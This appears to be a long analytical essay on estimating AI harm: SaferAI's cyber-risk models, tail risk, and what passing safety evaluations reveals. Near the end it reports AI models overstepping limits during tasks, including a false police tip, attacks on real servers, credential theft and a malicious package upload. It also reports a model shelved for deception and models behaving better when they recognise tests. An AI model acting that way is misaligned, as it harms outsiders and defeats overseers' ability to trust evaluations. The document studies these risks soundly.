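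For quantities such as the number of groups, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, a curve with a peak at the most likely value and a fixed minimum and maximum. The simulation doesn't just multiply the most likely values, because an average can be well above them. For example, a PERT curve that roughly fits the range of 1 to 40 groups has a most likely value of 10 but an average of about 18.

Even these baseline figures involve a lot of guesswork. Murray and colleagues found records that suggest roughly three to six victims a year per "affiliate", a customer of a service that rents out ransomware. A ten-person group would have 30 to 60 victims a year if each member is an affiliate, but three to six if the whole group is one affiliate. The model's inputs imply about 13.

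### What the experts thought AI would change

SaferAI estimated the effect of AI using two benchmarks, Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. It ordered the tasks by difficulty and asked experts a question of this form: if this is the hardest task an AI can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with that AI to complete this step?

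The answers link a benchmark score to an input, and that input to expected harm. SaferAI compared three levels: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and an AI that can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the highest level may now be more relevant.

Getting these answers takes a lot of work. The ransomware model alone required about 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a written explanation. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated the effects of AI only for the ransomware model. For all nine models, SaferAI also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst.

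On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The humans' estimates also became more heavy-tailed as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while the simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern.

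The best AI of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also attribute the decreases to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

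This can make the expected harm fall even when the best guess rises. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 groups, a range of 1 to 40, and an average of about 18. If a simulated expert then says AI will raise the number to 12, with a range of 8 to 16, the average falls to 12. The best guess has risen by 20%, but the expected harm has fallen by a third because the new range leaves out the high values.

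The benchmarks also don't test some relevant skills. The AI of October 2025 increased harm most in amateur phishing, partly because AI can write personalised emails. Neither benchmark measures how well AI writes persuasive emails, so the experts inferred this from its hacking skill. SaferAI acknowledges this gap and notes that AI systems don't all solve tasks in the same order of difficulty.

### Expected harm and the distribution of yearly losses

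The simulation produces a curve that shows the experts' uncertainty about average yearly harm, though it looks like a loss distribution. If the curve puts a 5% chance on more than $1 billion, then given that uncertainty, there is a 5% chance that the *average* is above $1 billion. This doesn't mean that losses will exceed $1 billion in one year out of 20.

To see the difference, suppose the inputs are known exactly and the expected harm is $104 million a year. The simulation would give that one number, with no spread at all. Two very different worlds fit it:

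- Criminals carry out about 128 separate successful attacks every year. The number varies by chance, typically by about 11, so the yearly loss stays close to $104 million.
- In 99 years out of 100 there are no successful attacks. In the other year, criminals exploit a flaw that many companies share and hit 12,800 of them, at a cost of $10.4 billion.

SaferAI's output would be the same for both worlds, even though an insurer with $1 billion in reserves would be safe in the first and go bankrupt within about a century in the second.

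The methodology paper clearly states that its simulation covers uncertainty about the inputs but leaves out chance variation in results from year to year. Yet its abstract says the method can support claims about the probability that annual cyber damages exceed some amount. The method currently supports only claims about the probability that *expected* annual damages exceed some amount.

Two nested simulations are a standard way to get the distribution of yearly losses. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension but left it out to keep their method simple. The outer simulation draws the uncertain inputs, as SaferAI's does now. For every draw, the inner simulation runs many years, with a random number of successful attacks per year and a random cost per attack. The share of simulated years with losses above $1 billion is the exceedance probability at $1 billion.

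An inner simulation would need a distribution of damage per attack, which SaferAI doesn't estimate. Murray and colleagues say in the cyber report that damage per attack is probably fat-tailed, and they recommend modelling the tail separately. An average should already include rare disasters, but they doubt that experts estimating one can intuitively judge the size and probability of extreme events. The methodology paper concludes that the method probably underestimates risk when tails are fat.

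Their ransom figures show how this could happen. They start from a typical payment of $106,000 and estimate the average at $550,000, because an earlier survey found the average ransom demand was about five times the median. If payments are lognormal with that median and average, one in 100 would exceed $7 million, and the largest 1% would make up about 30% of the total paid. An expert who thought only of typical payments would put the average at about a fifth of its true value.

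The PERT curves make the problem worse because they have a maximum. A curve that fits the range for recovery costs ends at about $2.2 million, so the simulation never uses an average cost above that. This may be reasonable for small companies, because each has a limited amount to lose. A maximum is riskier in SaferAI's two models of attacks on electricity networks, where the damage could depend heavily on how long the power stays off.

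The choice of scenarios also limits the tail of the estimated losses. SaferAI favoured types of attack that have been common in the past and treated each attack as having a single target. A self-spreading program that used AI to break into thousands of companies would not fit any of the nine models.

### When the factors rise together

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the quantities are uncorrelated. For two quantities X and Y,

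average of X × Y = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be high at the same time, and the simple product is then too low.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show how large this error can be for AI agents. They adapt a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the money lost times the amount owed. For an AI agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach (how many accounts, records or systems it can affect). Severity depends on how much of the harm people can detect and reverse in time.

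An attack on the agent can make all three worse. In their simulation, an agent takes 12 actions per customer session, and attackers manipulate it in 3% of sessions. Here is a simplified version with their inputs for financial harm:

| | Normal session | Attacked session | Average session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a harmful action | 4.7% | 91% | 7.3% |
| Share of the harm that is not recovered | 15% | 75% | 16.8% |
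| Reach (normal = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 1.045 |
| Product | 0.007 | 1.70 | 0.013 |

The true average is 0.97 × 0.007 + 0.03 × 1.70, or about 0.058, and attacked sessions account for 88% of it. Multiplying the averages in the last column gives 0.013, which is too low by a factor of 4.5.

The full simulation also includes irreversible money transfers. Multiplying averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true figure is $1,775. The error is much larger in the tail, where one session in 1,000 loses more than $373,000. Nagaraj and Lee invented the inputs for illustration, so these figures show how the error arises but don't measure the risk from any real agent.

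A common cause can also make many agents fail together. In the same simulation, a company with 256 independent agents would need a reserve of $153 per agent to cover its recoverable losses 99% of the time. If all the agents shared one underlying model, it would need $782 per agent. The expected loss per agent is $59 in both cases.

SaferAI's method accounts for some of these connections. The step probabilities are conditional on earlier steps, so they can be multiplied. The simulation also draws all its inputs from one expert at a time, so if an expert is pessimistic about several inputs, those pessimistic estimates are used together. But Murray and colleagues say they don't account for the covariance between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals.

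The error from multiplying averages grows with the size of the changes. Suppose AI is equally likely to have no effect or to double both the success rate and the number of attackers. Expected harm is then 2.5 times the baseline, while multiplying the two averages gives 2.25, which is only 10% too low. If AI might instead increase both tenfold, expected harm is 50.5 times the baseline, while multiplying the averages gives about 30, which is 40% too low.

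The same problem affects limits expressed as a probability multiplied by a severity, the kind that SaferAI's grading scheme rewards most. Suppose a company will accept up to $12 million of expected harm a year from one kind of attack, and believes there is an even chance that attackers will find its model barely useful or very useful:

- barely useful: 0.2% × $0.2 billion = $0.4 million
- very useful: 1.8% × $1.8 billion = $32.4 million

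The average probability is 1% and the average severity is $1 billion, so multiplying them gives $10 million, and the company would think it was within its limit. But the true expected harm is $16.4 million. A company can avoid this error by multiplying probability and severity within each case before averaging.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear reactors, to AI. As Murray and colleagues describe it, assessors multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. They then place the scenario in wide bands for likelihood and severity, the worst of which covers global catastrophes.

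Wide bands reflect the uncertainty in such thin evidence better than precise figures do, and they can cover much larger harms than SaferAI's curves do. Assessors can capture the tail by estimating a likelihood for every severity band, which gives a rough exceedance curve. If they assign each scenario only one band, they have to classify a cyberattack that usually costs $1 million but occasionally costs $10 billion by one loss or the other.

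### Have the models been checked?

SaferAI has tested its process, but not the accuracy of its harm estimates. In one test, it replaced three of the 12 probabilities in a ransomware scenario with false ones and asked a cybersecurity expert to review the scenario. The expert objected to all three. For instance, SaferAI had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%.

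This is encouraging but weak evidence. SaferAI tested only one expert and had warned them that some values might be false. The errors also partly cancelled out. The three false values would have lowered the estimated chance of a successful attack from 6.4% to 3.9%, so someone checking only the final result might have missed how wrong the inputs were.

Agreement between human and simulated experts is weak evidence too, because both could be wrong. A better test would compare predictions with what happens. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out attacks. It also expects that if AI masters BountyBench, ransomware attacks per group will rise enough for security companies to notice. But defences and AI systems will be changing at the same time, so it will be hard to tell what caused a rise.

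These tests would mostly check the model's predictions about frequent events, such as the number of attempts and the success rate at each step. A model could predict both accurately and still underestimate the loss from the worst attack by a factor of 100.

### Comparing safeguards or enforcing a limit

SaferAI's models are more reliable for comparisons than for totals, because errors that affect both sides of a comparison cancel out. If companies cut the chance that attackers can run malicious code from 50% to 40%, expected harm falls by 20%, whether there are ten criminal groups or 100. If better-protected backups and networks cut the chance of moving to other machines from 65% to 50%, it falls by 23%. A company that can afford only one of these measures can compare them without knowing the total harm. (Attackers may adapt, of course, and the models don't yet include defenders' responses.)

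AI companies' own safeguards are harder to judge this way. SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and suggests multiplying the harm by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. But skilled attackers are more likely to get past them and probably do more damage. If a safeguard stops 80% of attackers, but the other 20% would have caused half of the harm, it prevents only 50%of the harm.

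Comparisons also fail when a safeguard mainly affects the tail. In the two worlds described above, quickly fixing a flaw that thousands of companies share would prevent a $10.4 billion disaster in one and do much less in the other. A model that gives both worlds the same expected harm can't show where the fix would help more.

Whether a safeguard is judged good enough can depend on the risk measure. In another part of their simulation, Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500 on financial loss per session. With enough human review and ways to reverse mistakes, the loss exceeded in 1% of sessions falls below that limit, but the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions never does. If there is still a 0.1% chance of an irreversible $80,000 transfer, that transfer alone adds $8,000 to that average. The chance would have to fall to about 0.03% for the transfer to add only $2,500, so they recommend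 making the most dangerous actions impossible for the agent.

A binding limit requires a reliable estimate of total harm. One kind of limit, used in aviation, requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If the inputs to SaferAI's ransomware model are independent and roughly lognormal, the 90% range for expected yearly harm without AI spans a factor of about 150. A company could therefore choose inputs that keep it within a limit, as it could with Righetti's estimates for epidemics.

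The nine models also leave out many kinds of attack, so adding them up would not give the total risk from AI-assisted hacking. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and recommend using the models to set priorities. That seems right to me for routine attacks. For the rare attacks that could cause most of the harm, even the priorities are uncertain until someone models the damage per attack and the ways many attacks could succeed at once.

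## What does passing a safety evaluation say about the worst outcomes?

A pass is good evidence that a model doesn't often fail in the ways its evaluators tested. It is weak evidence about rare failures and very weak evidence about how much harm the worst of them could do.

### From many test results to one decision

An evaluation gate turns thousands of test results into one decision, such as whether a developer may release a model. In a common kind of safety test, evaluators send the model requests that it should refuse. A judge, usually another AI model, grades each answer, and a cutoff turns the grade into a pass or a fail. The evaluators then compare the share of failures with a limit. (Other gates test for dangerous abilities, as capability thresholds require.)

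Whether an attack counts as successful depends heavily on the choice of judge and cutoff. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) compares several ways to judge attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. One judge rates harm from 1 to 5 and counts any score of 3 or more as a successful attack, so a 3 counts the same as a 5. Another method searches the answer for 37 refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. A classifier for toxic language flagged only 3 of 1,040 answers and missed all 48 that the study labels successful, because most of those 48 gave harmful instructions without toxic wording.

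Even if the judge grades every response correctly, passing the evaluation doesn't show how often the model would fail in ways too rare for the test to catch, or how much harm each failure would do.

### How often could a model fail after a clean test?

If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So after 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The test result is also consistent with zero failures.

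Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result should change someone's estimate of a model's failure rate. Suppose a model fails either at some "high" rate or at half that rate, and both seem equally likely before the test. The model then gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in the well-known AdvBench test.

| High failure rate | Probability of the high rate after a clean test |
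| --- | --- |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 49% |

The clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate when failures are common, but almost no evidence when they are rare. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Better attacks can help more than extra prompts. If a skilled team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one unsuccessful attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If ordinary prompts instead cause failures 0.1% of the time in an unsafe model and 0.05% in a safe one, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds as much. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real evaluators rarely know how often their attacks would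 work on a safe model.

A developer can often fix the failures it finds, so it may care more about the kinds it hasn't found. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If four kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 1,000 trials, the estimate would be 0.4%.

A developer who keeps checking such an estimate might stop testing when it happens to look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. But the limit covers only how probable failures are, not how severe they are, so the remaining 0.1% might consist of badly formatted answers or of deleted databases.

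### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model can come close to failing without actually failing, and this gives evaluators more to work with than a count of zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures among far more prompts than they test. A model that refuses a request today may comply if somebody sends the same prompt 10,000 times. They call the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt its elicitation probability, p. Their method has four steps:

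- Measure p for each of a few hundred test prompts.
- Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
- Plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score against the score. Extreme value theory suggests that the top end of this plot will often be close to a straight line.
- Fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

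If the line holds, the exponent of the highest p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a p of 10^−8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1 for 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures, yet could expect at least one of 100,000 prompts after release to have about a 10% chance of producing one.

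Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents, extrapolating by up to three orders of magnitude. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. That share was 72% across all their settings for this task, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method that assumed a lognormal distribution was too low 72% of the time.

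Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring every possible harmful answer takes much more computation. The test prompts and the "deployment" prompts also came from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later showed this weakness in tests on real user prompts marked as toxic. It forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

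They say this can happen if the tail is heavier than the straight line assumes, or if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears after release. They built a password game to study the second problem. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none. A line fitted to the other prompts' scores can't predict how well those attacks work.

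Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, but a gentler version cut it by a factor of only about 3 on the real toxic prompts. They also warn that a model might learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

Other researchers have improved the measurement of p. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests and counted how many requests produced at least one harmful answer. Four of the models gave these results:

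| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of times a model answers each request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 answers per request it had given them to more.

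Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model and sampled from that instead. They gave each harmful answer a weight based on how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the copy gives a particular answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000 times, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With this method, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

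They also used extreme value theory to predict the riskiest prompts in a set they hadn't tested, and the predictions were accurate. This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues ran, because the new set was only just over twice as large and both sets contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

Developers can predict common failures by replaying real user traffic through a new model before they release it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared such predictions with what happened after the release of several GPT-5 models. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. These predictions, too, are about how often a failure occurs.

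### Weighting failures by severity

Multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, but that number can combine very different events. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates it under three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts gibberish, so a nonsensical answer adds as much to the total as working instructions for a weapon.

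Some researchers therefore grade how severe each failure is. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) uses a scale for AI agents on which level 0 means no consequential action and level 6 is among the worst results. One defence reduced the rate of successful attacks to zero, but in one episode (2%) the agent still reached level 4 by a different route, which the yes/no measure missed. With only about 50 episodes, even a result with no failures would have left an upper limit of about 6% on the true failure rate.

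Severity grades can also show progress that a failure rate leaves out. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI found that unsafe answers from a version of GPT-5 tended to be less severe than those from the older model o3. However, the four grades mix severity with likelihood. The top grade covers both answers that could lead to very severe harm and answers that are very likely to lead to moderate harm, so it can't show how much of the risk comes from the tail.

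Like the ratings in MIT's incident tracker, these grades only rank failures. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) reports that the odds of a more severe answer were 9.6 times as high for Pixtral Large as for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't mean Pixtral Large would do 9.6 times as much harm.

The weight given to each grade can determine which model looks safer. Suppose two models each take 10,000 tests:

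| | Minor failures | Severe failures | Total if severe = 10 minor | Total if severe = 100 minor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 99 | 1 | 109 | 199 |
| Model B | 35 | 5 | 85 | 535 |

Model B has the lower failure rate and still looks safer if a severe failure counts as much as ten minor ones, but Model A looks safer if a severe failure counts as much as more than 16. For heavy-tailed harms, the right number could be in the thousands.

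But high weights also make the comparison depend on very few events. If severe failures were equally common in both models, six of them would still split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. Grading mistakes also matter more. A grader who mistook one in every 100 minor failures for a severe one would roughly double Model A's severe count. Such mistakes are likely, given how often the AI Incident Database's curators disagree about severity.

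### A biology trial with no significant difference

Some evaluations test how people perform with a model's help, rather than testing the model alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

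Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The yes/no outcome also left out partial progress, since a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

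In Righetti's model of engineered epidemics, expected deaths are proportional to the number of people able to make a virus. If AI multiplied that number by 0.24 to 2.62, his baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year would become about 500 to 5,200. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with thousands of additional expected deaths a year.

Even this range doesn't bound the harm. It applies to novices using mid-2025 models, not to experts, later models or AI systems with specialised biology tools. Most of the novices were students, and 40% never showed the AI an image of their work. The trial measured whether people could complete harmless laboratory tasks, so it provides no evidence about whether AI could make an epidemic deadlier. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

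### Unequal incidents in one count

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The police marked the tip as spam and didn't investigate it.

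Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the report describing the false tip also describes models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data. A count of "unintended actions" gives all of these the same weight. The false tip did little damage because somebody recognised it as spam, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. So the harm that occurred is an imperfect guide to the harm the same behaviour could cause.

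An earlier Anthropic review shows why the unit of counting matters. Its main result, quoted by Willison (2026), was that six of 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved in three real-world incidents. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so counting runs gives that incident four times the weight of each of the others.

The incidents also did different kinds of damage. Android Authority reports that in the most serious one, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems before it was removed about an hour later. A more popular package could have reached thousands of systems.

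These runs weren't independent either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says all the cases in a later, larger review came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. One such mistake can affect many runs at once, so a long clean record is less reassuring than the 3/n rule would suggest.

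### The case for gates

Despite these problems, a gate can stop a release without anyone having to estimate the harm. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

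The decision prevented both small and large harms from GPT-6.1 Astra's release, whatever their distribution. But outsiders can't tell from it how bad the failures were. Deception could mean hiding from a user that a file is missing or hiding an attack on the company's own computers, which would call for very different precautions for the next model.

Gates are also harder to argue away than estimates of expected harm. In the example of Models A and B, a developer that wanted to release B could justify releasing it by choosing a severity weight below 16 after seeing the results. The developer would have less room to justify the release if it had already promised not to release any model with a failure rate above 0.5% or with even one severe failure.

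A developer can allow for uncertainty by setting the limit cautiously. For example, it could require 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would fail this gate about 78% of the time. Rejecting acceptable models this often may be reasonable when failures could kill people, but excessive when they only waste a few hours of a user's time. The developer therefore needs a rough idea of severity to decide how cautious the gate should be.

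### What a severity report would add

The safety standards that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, draw on define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. A developer could keep a simple verdict and publish the results for each level of severity beside it. Suppose a model fails 41 of 11,100 tests, or 0.37%, and passes a gate with a limit of 0.5%. The breakdown might look like this:

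| Worst plausible result of a failure | Tests | Failures | 95% upper limit on failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 10,000 | 40 | 0.52% |
| Serious | 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% |
| Catastrophic | 100 | 0 | 3% |

The catastrophic row has no failures, yet its upper limit is about six times as high as the others. The overall pass depends almost entirely on tests of minor failures. Readers who saw only the verdict wouldn't know this, and the developer might not notice it either. Another 9,900 tests in the last row, all without a failure, would lower its limit to 0.03%.

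The breakdown would also help people estimate harm after release. If users made 1,000 requests of the catastrophic kind, a 3% failure rate would mean 30 failures. Someone would still have to estimate how many of those would cause real damage, and how much, because test results are "only indicators of risk" (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*).

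### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. Upstox reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was being evaluated, and generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected it was. Anthropic described the effect as moderate and said it had other evidence, including pilot deployments and tools for studying the model's internal workings.

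A clean result can be much less informative if the model recognises even some of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1%. It has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a failure, compared with about 1 in 23,000 if it recognised none of them. After such a clean run, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 0.3%, although the true rate in real use is 1%.

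More tests of the same kind don't solve this, because a model that recognised every test could pass a million as easily as a thousand. Kaur likewise argues that when a model adopts one strategy for everything it takes to be a test, the results together can't provide more information than that strategy does.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort estimates of how severe its failures are even more than estimates of how often it fails, because tests of catastrophic behaviour may be easier to recognise. Suppose 10% of a model's failures in real use are severe, and it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests for minor failures and 99% of those for severe ones, only about 0.2% of the failures that evaluators see will be severe, so their report will greatly understate how heavy the tail is.

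The error can also go the other way, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks that it would avoid in ordinary use. In the cybersecurity incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and it attacked real systems as part of the exercise. Evaluators can't correct for either effect with a fixed adjustment unless they know what the model believed in each test and how that belief changed its behaviour.
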